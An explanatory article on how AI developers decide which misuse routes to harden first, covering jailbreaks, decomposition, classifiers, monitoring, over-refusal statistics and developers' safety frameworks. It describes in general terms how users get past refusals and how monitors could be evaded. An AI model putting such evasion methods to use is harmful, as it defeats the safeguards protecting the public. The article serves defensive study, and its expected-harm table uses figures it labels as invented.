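# How AI developers decide which misuse of a public language model to guard against first

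## Misuse routes, safeguards and the cost of strengthening them

A large language model is a program, trained on a great deal of text, that answers questions and carries out written instructions. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run these models on their own servers and let the public use them through a chat page or a programming interface. Most people want help with essays, code or spreadsheets, but a few want help with fraud, computer break-ins or weapons. Developers try to keep their models from giving such help by using technical measures called safeguards, none of which is complete. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts from over 30 countries, concluded that developers still cannot fully prevent their models from giving even well-known and openly harmful help, such as instructions for committing crimes. Developers therefore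 have to decide which kinds of misuse to make harder first, by weighing the harm each fix would prevent against its cost.

### The harm sought and the manner of asking

A misuse route is a way for a user to get harmful help from a model, defined by the harm the user wants to cause and how the user asks for help. For example, a user who wants ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) may ask for it openly or claim to be testing an employer's defences. These are separate routes to the same harm, and blocking the first does not necessarily block the second.

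Developers often struggle to tell from the text of a request whether answering it would cause harm. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. "Dual use" means that the same help serves attackers and defenders. Writing ransomware is prohibited, and ordinary debugging is benign. Penetration testing, in which a company hires someone to try to break into its systems, is harder to classify because a request for help with it looks much like a request for help with a real break-in. The two differ only in who is asking and whether the systems' owner has given permission, and a typed message rarely proves either.

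Requests for forbidden content range from blunt to elaborate. As a harmless example, suppose a bookshop runs an assistant that must never give away the ending of a detective novel.

A customer who types "Who is the murderer?" makes a plain harmful request, because the customer shows the aim openly and doesn't try to get round the safeguards.

Another customer uses a false pretext, claiming to be the novel's proofreader and asking to check the last chapter. The shop might want to grant this request to a real proofreader, who would word it the same way.

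Decomposition means splitting a harmful task into questions that each look harmless. For example, if a model won't reveal the murderer in a mystery novel, a user could ask which characters appear in the final chapter, who inherits the house and who owned a boat, then work out the answer. The *International AI Safety Report* lists decomposition as a jailbreaking strategy. It differs from the others because no single message contains anything objectionable. It also requires more skill, because the user has to know which questions to ask and how to combine the answers.

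A jailbreak, in the strict sense, is an input designed to make a model or its filters allow what the developer meant them to block. Some jailbreaks are narrow and unblock only one specific behaviour. In the bookshop, a strangely worded message might get the assistant to reveal the ending of one novel but no others. A universal jailbreak is a single reusable technique that unblocks most harmful requests in a domain. An example would be a paragraph that a customer could paste in front of any question to learn the ending of almost any book in the shop.

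The difference between narrow and universal jailbreaks is a matter of degree. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) count a technique as universal if it consistently gets past the safeguards on a majority of the target questions in a domain. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the most serious jailbreaks also keep the answers detailed and correct, whereas many disguises that get past a filter make the model's answers worse. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) classes jailbreaks as minor if they unblock only requests that the developer was blocking as a precaution and that are very unlikely to do harm.

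A universal jailbreak matters most when the harm takes many steps. Anthropic assumes that a person without expertise who wanted to build a weapon of mass destruction would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. A trick they had to reinvent for each question would not get them far, but a universal jailbreak might. Finding one may take a great deal of effort, but anyone who gets a copy can skip much of that work. A route's place in the range therefore does not show how dangerous it is, because when one short answer is enough to do the damage, a plain request that works is as bad as any jailbreak.

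### The layers a developer can strengthen

Hardening means changing a model, or the system around it, so that a misuse route fails more often or takes the user more effort. Developers usually combine several imperfect safeguards, a practice they call defence in depth. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* distinguishes safeguards that stop someone with access to a model from getting harmful output, safeguards that stop would-be misusers from getting access, and maintenance that keeps both working as attackers learn.

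The innermost layer is refusal training. After its initial training, a model has broad abilities but no built-in rules about using them. The developer then trains it on example conversations, including some in which it declines a harmful request. Next, people or another model applying written principles compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to favour the preferred ones. This changes how the model tends to behave but leaves most of its knowledge in place. Refusal training works best on plainly harmful requests because they look most like the examples. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a survey of practice among the large developers, notes that a model that refuses a direct request may still comply when the user rephrases it, splits it into steps or changes its context. Developers respond with adversarial training, in which they collect successful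 attacks and train the model to handle them properly.

Safeguard classifiers are separate models that read requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. An input classifier checks the request before the model answers. An output classifier checks the answer as the model generates it and can stop it partway through. An input classifier may miss a disguised request that seems harmless until the answer begins, and an output classifier may miss a coded answer because it doesn't see the request. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built what they call an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. All of these classifiers produce a score, and the developer sets the threshold above which the system blocks.

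Classifiers are the main defence against jailbreaks, including universal ones, because a trick that works on the model must also get past a second system. They suit harms whose subject matter the developer can describe precisely, such as the production of chemical weapons. They are weakest against decomposition, where a user splits a harmful request into innocent questions, because a classifier that sees one question at a time has little evidence of misuse. The Frontier Model Forum warns that users can also spread the questions across several accounts.

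Monitoring after the fact means reviewing past conversations. Nobody is waiting for the result, so the developer can use slower and more powerful classifiers than would be practical in real time, compare many conversations from the same account, and pass doubtful cases to human reviewers. It can then close the account or, in severe cases, go to the police. This gives the best chance of catching decomposition, where the harmful purpose shows only in the pattern of requests, and of noticing somebody who spends days trying to build a jailbreak. It does little about a single answer that is dangerous in itself, because the user already has it.

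The remaining layer is restricted access, in which the developer blocks a risky capability for the general public and opens it to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. Anthropic manually grants such access to customers with a legitimate need for answers that its classifiers would block. It considers whether the organisation is genuine, whether it complies with Anthropic's policies and how well it protects its information. Restricted access is well suited to stopping users who give a false pretext, because the developer relies on evidence from outside the chat rather than on what the user types. It fails if somebody steals a vetted customer's credentials, so Anthropic also pays outside firms to watch for leaked ones.

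Of these four layers, only refusal training remains when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, and the *International AI Safety Report* notes that users can remove its safeguards much more easily and that the developer cannot recall the copies. This limits what hardening a hosted model can achieve. Some blocked users give up, but others switch to another route or model, which is called displacement. Each user who finds equally good help elsewhere reduces the block's benefit.

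### The vocabulary of testing

Developers look for gaps in their safeguards by red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system produce harmful output. Human testers may be staff, hired specialists or members of the public whom the developer pays for each flaw they report.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts in a test that obtain the harmful output. This rate depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. If one try in twenty succeeds and the tries are independent, someone who tries ten times has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. A developer could therefore report either 5% or 40% for the same system, making it look fairly safe or rather unsafe.

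Uplift is how much more a model helps a person cause harm than the other tools available to them. For example, if every review of a detective novel names the murderer, an assistant that reveals the name breaks its rule against spoilers but gives no uplift.

Residual risk is the risk of harm that remains after safeguards are in place. It depends not only on how often attempts to get past them succeed, but also on how many people try, how long they persist and what they could do with the output. The Frontier Model Forum describes early attempts by some developers and outside researchers to estimate residual risk by combining test data on the safeguards with experts' judgements about the likely attackers.

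### What hardening costs

Developers don't close every misuse route they know of, because stronger safeguards have drawbacks. The one users notice most is over-refusal, the blocking of legitimate requests. No classifier separates harmful requests from harmless ones perfectly, so a developer that wants to miss very few harmful requests has to block some requests that are probably fine. Anthropic calls these deliberately blocked requests a safety margin, and made the margin larger for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, than for any earlier launch.

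Even a low refusal rate can block many harmless requests on a large service. According to Cunningham and colleagues, an early version of Anthropic's classifiers refused 0.38% of real traffic, and a newer version flagged 0.05% in a month-long trial in December 2025. On a service with a million requests a day, that is 3,800 refusals against 500. If fewer than 50 of the million requests are truly harmful, more than nine in ten refusals block harmless requests even at the lower rate. These classifiers cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a developer that added fraud, hacking and other kinds of misuse would presumably add mistaken refusals with each. A filter for biological weapons will also mistakenly refuse biologists far more often than people whose work is unrelated to biology.

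A classifier that reads every message also adds computing and delay, because it is a second model to run. The early version added 23% to the computing needed. The newer system first screens all traffic with a check that needs very little computing, because it reuses calculations the main model has already made while writing its answer. Only about 5.5% of traffic then goes to a full classifier. Cunningham and colleagues report that this takes roughly a fortieth of the computing their exchange classifier needed when it read everything. For this kind of safeguard, at least, computing is probably no longer the deciding factor.

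Staff time has not become cheaper in the same way. Human reviewers are slow and read what may be private conversations, and staff also have to vet customers who ask for wider access. In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards by moving staff from other teams, which took them away from their previous work. Monitoring also requires a developer to keep records that customers may not want kept. Anthropic requires customers' data to be held for 30 days for Fable 5 so that it can study jailbreaks, and its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* acknowledges that this has real drawbacks for its relationships with customers.

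Fixing an ordinary software bug usually closes that particular hole, but fixing a jailbreak is less certain to work. A jailbreak exploits the way a model generalises from its training, and there is often no faulty line of code to correct. The developer adds examples of the attack to the training data of the model or the classifier and hopes that the training also works against similar attacks, though it may not. The *International AI Safety Report* calls the result a game of cat and mouse, since developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it and attackers keep finding new ones. A broader fix catches more variants of an attack but also more innocent requests, and the Frontier Model Forum names repeated patching as a cause of over-refusal.

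The time a fix takes varies just as widely. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that it could often adjust a classifier against a newly found technique within one to ten days, but that an attack exposing a fundamental weakness might need new defences that take weeks or months to build. While engineers are building those defences, they are not available to work on other misuse routes.

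## Arguments for and against closing plain harmful requests first

While engineers work on one misuse route, the others stay as they were. For many harms, it is right to start with plain harmful requests, since there seems little point in studying elaborate jailbreaks while a model still helps anyone who asks outright. But this is probably the wrong order for a few severe harms, because developers have already blocked most plain requests for them and the remaining danger comes from the small number of people who get round the safeguards.

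### Expected harm and the value of a fix

One way to compare routes is to estimate the harm each would cause in a year if the developer left it alone:

expected harm = attempts × share that succeed × chance that a success causes extra harm × loss per harm

An attempt here is one person trying to get help with one kind of harm by one route, and it succeeds if the model gives the help. Most successes cause no additional harm, because the person loses interest, fails at a later step, or could have found the same help with a search engine or a rival model. The third factor accounts for all of this, so uplift enters the calculation there. The loss can be measured in dollars, deaths or any other unit a developer can add up.

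A fix rarely removes all of a route's harm, and it has costs of its own:

value of a fix = (harm removed − harm that returns through displacement − cost of over-refusal) ÷ effort

If the third factor already allows for what a blocked user could do with a rival model, a developer that also subtracts that user as displaced counts that user twice. In the example below, displacement therefore means only switching to another route on the same model.

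Over-refusal was already a concern in 2023, when Anderljung and Hazell's *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* described the balance between stopping misuse and preserving legitimate use as the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. Filters at the time were crude enough that OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 refused a request for an image of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. Anderljung and Hazell thought restrictions on what a model can do were justified when the possible harm is high, other measures are insufficient and the developer has a targeted way to intervene. Those other measures include ones that apply after the model has answered, such as an email filter, which can catch a fraudulent message whoever wrote it. The case for a blunt block inside the model is therefore weaker for fraud than for a harm that nobody can intercept later.

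Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work out a fuller version of the expected-harm calculation. Their attacker is a novice with less than $30,000, and an attempt in their model means more than two weeks of work towards a large-scale harm. In place of a single success rate they use a curve that gives the chance of causing the harm after a given amount of time:

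risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here, a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage per success, p(t) is the chance that someone who spends time t succeeds, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying. The developer calculates this risk once for the assistant with its safeguards and once for a world without the assistant. The difference is the harm the assistant adds.

The developer treats safeguards as a delay when estimating risk. Testers measure how long it takes to get a given number of harmful requests past the safeguards, and the developer shifts the curve showing the chance of success over time to the right by that amount. Suppose a novice using an unprotected model would reach a 5% chance of success after 30 days, and getting round the safeguards takes another 60. The novice now reaches 5% on day 90, and anyone who gives up before then never reaches it. A safeguard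 that everyone could eventually get round may therefore remove most of the risk if few people persist.

### A worked example with invented numbers

All the figures in this table are invented and describe no real model.

| Route | Attempts a year | Share that succeed | Chance that a success causes extra harm | Loss per harm | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, plain request | 100,000 | 20% | 1% | $2,000 | $400,000 |
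| Fraud, jailbreak | 2,000 | 50% | 1% | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| Pathogen, plain request | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000,000 | $1 trillion | $1 million |
| Pathogen, jailbreak | 20 | 30% | 1 in 100,000 | $1 trillion | $60 million |

Of the 100,000 people who ask plainly for help with fraud, 20,000 get it. Only 200 of them cause a loss that would not otherwise have happened, and at $2,000 each, these losses total $400,000. Jailbreaks cause a twentieth as much in losses.

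Suppose the developer blocks every plain fraud request, and 10,000 of the blocked users move to a published jailbreak that works half the time. Then 5,000 of them succeed, and 50 of those cause a loss, for a total of $100,000 in harm. The net gain is $300,000, before subtracting anything for over-refusal.

The order of the two fixes changes how much harm each one removes. Once the plain route is closed, the jailbreak route has 12,000 users and causes $120,000 of harm, so closing it removes six times as much harm as it would have before. Closing the jailbreak route first would have removed $20,000 of harm, but $8,000 of that would have returned if all 2,000 users had gone back to asking plainly. Both orders end with the full $420,000 removed, but starting with the plain route removes most of it sooner, which matters if the second fix takes months.

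For pathogens, by contrast, jailbreaks account for more expected harm than plain requests. Nearly all plain requests already fail, and the one that gets through in a year carries $1 million of expected harm. Only 20 people try a jailbreak, but six succeed, and the example assumes that someone who goes to this trouble is ten times as likely to act on the answer. The expected harm from jailbreaks is therefore $60 million.

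This reversal occurs mainly because 20% of plain fraud requests succeed, compared with 0.1% of plain pathogen requests. If more than 6% of plain pathogen requests succeeded, they would cause more harm than pathogen jailbreaks, as is already the case for fraud. The assumed difference in seriousness matters less, since without it pathogen jailbreaks would still cause six times as much harm as plain requests. The number of attempts doesn't explain the reversal, because plain requests outnumber jailbreaks 50 to 1 for both harms. The trillion-dollar loss explains why pathogens outrank fraud, but not why the jailbreak outranks the plain request, since the loss is the same on both pathogen routes. Closing plain requests first is therefore a sensible rule when many of them still succeed, but a poor one when almost none do.

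Accounting for effort can change the ranking again. If closing the plain fraud route takes an engineer 10 weeks, the developer gains $30,000 per week of work. If halving the success of pathogen jailbreaks takes 200 weeks, the gain is still $150,000 per week, ignoring over-refusal and displacement. With less extreme numbers, a quick fix to a smaller problem would often rank first.

A real developer would struggle to estimate some of the numbers in such a calculation. It can count refused requests in its logs, but it is most likely to have missed the disguised requests that succeeded. It can estimate success rates by testing, but the chance that a success leads to extra harm is much harder to estimate, at least for pathogens, because there is hardly any experience to base it on. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the few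 controlled trials of AI help with biology as mixed. In the invented example, the jailbreak route leads to a catastrophe about once in 17,000 years, so a developer whose estimate was wrong by a factor of a hundred would almost certainly see no sign of the error.

An error of that size would leave the pathogen jailbreak only just ahead of plain fraud. If the true chance were one in 100 million instead of one in 100,000, the pathogen jailbreak would carry $60,000 of expected harm and plain fraud would come first. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their own version, which they call "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They prefer it to having no model, but warn that combining many cautious assumptions leads to false alarms that burden companies needlessly. Comparing two routes to the same harm is probably more reliable than comparing fraud with pathogens, because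 the loss per harm cancels out.

### The cheapest route and displacement

The best argument for blocking plain harmful requests early is that someone who wants harmful help will usually get it in the easiest way available. If plain requests work, this person never needs a jailbreak, so making jailbreaks ten times harder makes no difference to them. The argument applies to any harm, as long as plain requests really do work.

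By the same reasoning, refusing plain requests makes misuse only as hard as the next-easiest method. If a slight rewording gets the same answer, the refusal delays the user by a few seconds. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing at the UK AI Security Institute, reported that jailbreaking a model took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content, so refusing plain requests delayed a skilled user far longer for biology than for most other subjects. But a jailbreak that takes a specialist ten minutes may take a beginner a whole evening, and many beginners would presumably give up.

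The cost of jailbreaking also differs between models. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard (2026)*, the research non-profit FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks against four leading models and estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for each. It defined a universal jailbreak as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. For xAI's Grok 4.5, a jailbreak that worked in every domain tested cost $58, and one for cyberattacks alone cost $24. A universal jailbreak for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one by this method would cost more than $14,000. These estimates are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit and makes little effort to improve on it. Building such a toolkit would cost far more, but an expert attacker could do better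 with it. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold.

A gap this wide makes displacement between models a serious problem. FAR.AI expects that an attacker refused by one model will try several others until they give up, attract attention or find one that complies. Public safety therefore depends heavily on the capable model within reach that has the weakest safeguards. That need not be the least capable one, because Davies found that capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks.

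Blocked users can also switch to downloadable models. Van hamme argues in *Jailbreaking* that attackers have little reason to try to get around a commercial model's filters when they can run an open-weight model whose safeguards somebody has already removed. He concludes that jailbreaks of commercial models do little harm at present, but expects them to matter more as models become more capable. If he is right about the present, his point is an equally strong argument against blocking plain harmful requests, since those users could also switch to an open-weight model. The argument is weaker where the best hosted models are much more capable than the open ones, because users who switch get worse help.

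Older research on internet crime suggests that even small obstacles can work. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), a Microsoft Research report, examines why most internet users come to no harm each year although nearly all have some weakness an attacker could exploit. It argues that a criminal who attacks people in bulk has to make a profit on average. Knowing a dog's name may occasionally get a criminal into its owner's bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

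A fraudster who uses a language model to write to thousands of people is in a similar position, and an extra cost for each message could make the fraud unprofitable. But once the fraudster finds a rewording that works, a script can reuse it thousands of times, so the extra cost comes only once. An obstacle has to keep recurring to hurt a mass attacker, as when the developer closes accounts and the fraudster must open new ones.

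Herley (2016) argues in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that trying to protect against every possible attack is appropriate where security has to be very high, but does not scale to financially motivated crime against two billion internet users. Much the same seems true of misuse. A developer can accept that some fraud requests get through and concentrate on reducing the total, but a single success with pathogens might be a disaster, so rare and difficult routes to them deserve more attention than their frequency alone would justify.

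### Skilled users and copied jailbreaks

Defenders of the plain-first rule can also point out that most people who misuse a model probably make little effort, a claim that can be partly checked against records of real misuse. If so, a refusal that stops only casual users would still stop most misusers. Critics can object that most misusers may account for little of the harm. In the worked example, 20 people with a jailbreak account for 60 times as much expected harm as 1,000 people who ask plainly for the same thing.

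That figure depends on an assumption about who jailbreaks models. Persistence is some evidence of serious intent, but being good at wording requests doesn't make someone skilled in a laboratory. The most dangerous experts may not need the model, since they already know most of what it could tell them, and a government can hire its own experts. A jailbreak probably matters most to people who are competent and determined but lack some particular expertise. There may be very few of them, and nobody has a good way to count them.

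Jailbreaks can also be copied. Suppose somebody publishes the pathogen jailbreak in the example and 180 more people try it. Even if they are no more serious than the people who ask plainly, they add $54 million of expected harm to the original $60 million. A published universal jailbreak is nearly as easy to use as a plain request, so a developer should probably treat it as just as urgent.

How quickly the developer has to act depends on the harm. Clymer and colleagues simulated a case in which a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all of a model's safeguards. The risk rose gradually because the simulated novices were at different stages of long projects. With their example settings, it took three months to pass the acceptable limit, which left time for a developer that had promised to respond within one month. Their imagined developer also pays for reports of new jailbreaks, and buys them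 on black markets when the price falls to what a novice might pay. These measures help little if a few answers are enough to do the damage. Clymer and colleagues say their method is hard to apply to such harms, and they leave the fast ones as an open problem.

### Responsibility, cost and detection

Anyone can list plain harmful requests before launch, so a developer has little excuse if its model answers one, whereas it can at least say that nobody knew about a new jailbreak. This is a reasonable argument about responsibility, which companies have obvious reasons to care about, but it is a weaker argument about harm. A journalist who gets a model to repeat something from a library book embarrasses the company, but the answer gives almost no extra help to someone who wants to cause harm. A developer that ranked fixes by embarrassment would put far too much work into such cases. The excuse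 for jailbreaks also doesn't last long, because once someone publishes one, the developer can foresee its use too.

Plain requests are also easy to test. A developer can run a few thousand of them through a model automatically, count the answers and repeat the test after every change, without skilled attackers. Fixing the failures often takes little effort too, because refusal training works well on plain requests. A fix is worth more when it takes less effort, so this is a strong argument for closing plain requests first. The argument weakens as the work proceeds. In the example, eliminating the last 0.1% of plain pathogen requests could save at most $1 million. The requests that remain by then are often ambiguous, and a stricter rule would refuse many more legitimate users.

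Work on jailbreaks is not always expensive, either. FAR.AI says that every weakness it found belongs to a known class for which other developers already run a defence, so a company behind its competitors can copy much of what it needs. Davies reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within about six months, and attributed the gains to engineering investment, not to the models' greater intelligence. Further progress presumably costs the leading developers more, because they have nobody to copy.

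The last argument for closing plain requests first is that it makes misuse easier to detect. A biology student and a would-be poisoner may ask similar questions, but the student has little reason to paste in a known jailbreak. If the model refuses plain requests, anyone determined to get an answer has to start behaving suspiciously, and the developer can look for that behaviour without judging the biology. Failed attempts also leave traces. Bans then delay anyone who continues, and Clymer and colleagues suggest a way to measure the delay. The main testers keep their accounts but have time added to their scores whenever the system would have banned them. A separate team works out how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks.

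A plain harmful request, however, is the clearest evidence of intent a developer is likely to get, and it can be recorded whether or not the model answers. Once people learn that plain requests fail, the more careful ones will stop making them, and some will turn to a false pretext or to decomposition, which are harder to spot. A published jailbreak that works the first time also leaves no failed attempts to detect. Detection is a good reason to watch for jailbreaks and keep records of refused requests, but only a modest reason to close the plain route first.

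### Robust models or monitoring

These arguments assume that a developer reduces misuse mainly by making the model or its filters harder to fool. In an exchange on the online forum LessWrong, the question came up of whether preventing the most catastrophic kinds of misuse requires this. Aidan O'Gara had argued for more research on adversarial robustness, meaning a system's ability to behave properly when somebody deliberately tries to make it fail. He pointed out that models trained to refuse still gave way to attacks, and that a decade of research and thousands of papers had produced few lasting defences.

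Ryan Greenblatt replied that a company could manage with models no more robust than GPT-4 and Claude 2, the leading models of the time. He expanded his comments in 2024 into Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*. His plan against bioterrorism begins by removing the relevant biology from the main model's training data. Users who need biology get a separate, more expensive service that requires proof of identity, such as a passport. Several different monitoring models check the traffic for signs of bioterrorism or jailbreaking, and human experts read the most suspicious queries. If they find evidence of either, the company bans the user permanently, and it refers suspected bioterrorists to the police.

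The plan relies on a weapon requiring many answers. Greenblatt supposes that human experts can read the most suspicious 0.1% of queries, that this catches any given dangerous query only 5% of the time, and that a would-be terrorist needs answers to 100 such queries. The chance of getting all 100 past the monitors is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so the company catches the user in 99.4% of cases. Among 200 such people, about one would be expected to escape detection. He therefore proposes that the company shut down the service or tighten its checks if more than three police investigations are open at once.

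The arithmetic assumes that each query has an independent chance of being caught, which is the weakest part of the argument. Someone who finds a disguise that reliably fools the monitors will probably fool them a hundred times in a row. Greenblatt answers that finding such a disguise takes practice, and that a user who practises on the live system will lose the account before getting good at it. Using several monitors, some of which see only part of the conversation, makes the task harder. But an attacker could practise on a copy of the system built from open models, so Greenblatt proposes a test in which red teams do that and then try to get about 50 dangerous queries through without being caught.

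The number of answers a user needs matters just as much. If 10 answers were enough, the same monitors would catch the user only about 40% of the time, and if one were enough, 5%. Greenblatt thinks a few very good answers are unlikely to help much with a biological weapon, but acknowledges that the disagreement may depend on this.

He treats cybercrime differently because thousands of people already hack for a living, so a model that is not far better than they are does harm mainly by making hacking cheaper. Keeping the damage under $100 million might require only keeping criminal queries below 100,000, whereas even a few hundred queries about biological weapons could be too many. The monitors can therefore miss more, but they have to cover the main service, where strict identity checks may be impossible and customers may object to having their queries read.

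O'Gara's main reply was that the monitors are themselves models that people can fool, and that the less reliable they are, the more humans have to read. He estimated that paying people $15 an hour to read every query from a typical subscriber, at 15 seconds each, would cost $18.75 a month out of a $20 subscription. Under Greenblatt's approach, people would need to read only a tiny fraction of those queries. Both wanted several layers of defence, and both thought that greater robustness would make monitoring cheaper. Neither approach has since made the other unnecessary. Some developers have made their models much harder to jailbreak, as FAR.AI's results show, and Anthropic, for one, has also adopted monitoring and vetted access.

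Readers raised further objections in the comments on the LessWrong version, *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*. One expected the plan to fail once models surpass human experts, since a few answers might then be dangerous and governments would have a reason to attack the system. Another imagined being a biology student who studies viruses to make vaccines, gets banned by mistake and switches to a competitor with looser rules. A company that monitors carefully would then lose customers, including some dangerous ones, to a company that doesn't.

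A commenter who tests models for bioweapon risk objected that the hard part was open-weight models, which the plan does not cover. Greenblatt agreed that they need a separate solution, such as not releasing the most dangerous ones. The commenter also guessed that the open models of 2024, suitably retrained, raised both the chance that someone would try to make a bioweapon and the chance that they would succeed, each by a factor closer to 4 than to 1.25. Two factors of 4 would make the risk 16 times as high, while two factors of 1.25 would raise it by about 60%. Because informed people consider a range this wide, no developer should trust a ranking that depends on the exact figure.

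Monitoring changes which misuse a developer has to guard against first. If a harm takes hundreds of queries, a few plain requests that slip through may matter less than the chance to notice the person making them. But a fraudster may need only one convincing letter, so safeguards against that kind of harm have to work on the first request.

Some defences do not depend on the model. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* recommends first guarding the physical steps that a biological attack requires, such as ordering DNA or obtaining specialised equipment. The post treats open-weight release as the strongest objection to relying on such measures alone, and favours stricter tests before release. But as long as an attacker has to order DNA, a supplier that checks its orders can stop them, whichever model they used and however they worded their requests.

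## What developers' policies and system cards put first

Developers set out their priorities in frontier safety frameworks and system cards. A frontier safety framework is a standing policy in which a company names the catastrophic harms it plans for, describes how capable a model would have to be to make those harms more likely, and lists the safeguards it would then add. A system card is a report that a company publishes when it releases a model, with results from its own tests and sometimes from outside testers. Both suggest roughly the same order of priority. Companies expect a model to refuse undisguised harmful requests on any subject, and they reserve their strongest defences against jailbreaks for a few subjects, chiefly biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks.

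### The harms and attackers in the frameworks

In May 2025, Anthropic activated a stricter set of protections, AI Safety Level 3, for its model Claude Opus 4 under its Responsible Scaling Policy. The safeguards on the model's answers targeted only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic designed them to stop a person or small group with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree. It built them mainly against universal jailbreaks, and said that it did not intend them to stop every request for a single, widely available fact. This priority is consistent with the pathogen example in the previous section, because one fact from a textbook gives almost no uplift.

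The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up the development of better models). To be included, a risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Ordinary fraud, however common, probably doesn't meet these criteria, because its losses build up gradually and a company has time to respond.

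OpenAI rates a model High if it could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and Critical if it could open up new ones. For biology at the High level, the assumed attacker is again a novice with some basic training. For cybersecurity at the Critical level, the concern is what the model can do by itself, so the human attacker hardly matters. Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* describes the two abilities that trigger the strictest safeguards: finding and exploiting new security flaws, and planning and carrying out a novel attack, both with little or no human involvement. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the first OpenAI model to reach that level.

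Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework covers similar weapons and cyber risks, as well as harmful manipulation, meaning the use of a model to change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. For weapons, Google DeepMind considers attackers with low to medium resources and asks whether the model would cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. This is the closest of the large developers' definitions to the expected-harm calculation described earlier.

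Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 started from catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons, and considered attackers ranging from low-skilled people to experts. It is unusual in covering fraud, listing widespread economic damage from scams among the cyber outcomes Meta wanted to prevent. A harm that looks minor in each case can therefore count as catastrophic if a company considers the total damage.

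xAI set the most explicit target for refusals. In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, it proposed to deploy a model only if the model answered fewer than one in 20 restricted queries. A single answer rate of this kind is easy to check but leaves a lot open. It does not distinguish a model that fails at random from one that fails every time somebody uses a particular trick, and only the second has a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI's later finding that a jailbreak covering every domain it tested cost $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 shows how much that difference can matter.

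### Tests for plain requests and tests for jailbreaks

Companies largely test the two tracks differently, as expected if they really work on two tracks. To test for forbidden content in general, OpenAI has used a standard set of requests and a harder "challenge" set. An automated grader checks whether the model produced anything unsafe and, separately, whether it answered benign requests. OpenAI runs its jailbreak tests apart from these.

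The leading models now fail few tests of the first kind. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi reviews the system card for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. He says the harmlessness scores slipped somewhat but most are still very high. He suspects that in many of the apparent failures the model answered sensibly and the scoring rules were wrong, but he finds it odd that Anthropic allowed the slippage. One possible explanation is that Anthropic doesn't consider the last few failures worth much effort, which would be reasonable if most of them are ambiguous requests.

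Companies report larger changes for jailbreaks, where there is more room to improve. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got past the model fell by almost four fifths. OpenAI attributes the gain to new training techniques, so the figure seems to measure the model's own refusals. Classifiers around the model may stop some of the remaining requests.

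For Fable 5, the June 2026 predecessor of Fable 5.2, Anthropic instead reports that paid outside testers found no universal jailbreaks in more than 1,000 hours of searching. According to ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class AI model*, Anthropic then brought in specialist red-teaming organisations, which also found none.

These results cannot show which company's model is safer, because OpenAI counted how many prompts in a fixed set the model refused, while Anthropic tested whether anyone could find a universal jailbreak. A model might refuse 91.5% of the prompts in such a set and still have a universal jailbreak among the other 8.5%, or it might have many narrow failures and no universal jailbreak.

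The two-track description fits biology better than cybersecurity. OpenAI says in the GPT-5.6 system card that its cyber safeguards focus on "making malicious use at scale harder" while leaving room for the everyday work of securing systems. Like the approach to fraud in the previous section, this aims to limit total harm instead of stopping every request. But a single success becomes more serious as models become able to carry out whole attacks, and Astra's Critical rating suggests that OpenAI now treats at least part of cybersecurity more like biology.

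The tracks are also connected, because a company can make up for weak resistance to jailbreaks by refusing more requests. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and its smaller sibling GPT-6.2 Sol had become worse at resisting jailbreaks. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI responded by adjusting the boundary at which the models refuse high-risk requests, which partly offset the decline. OpenAI presumably moved the boundary towards refusal. If so, the models now refuse some people with borderline but honest requests because of a weakness that only jailbreakers exploit.

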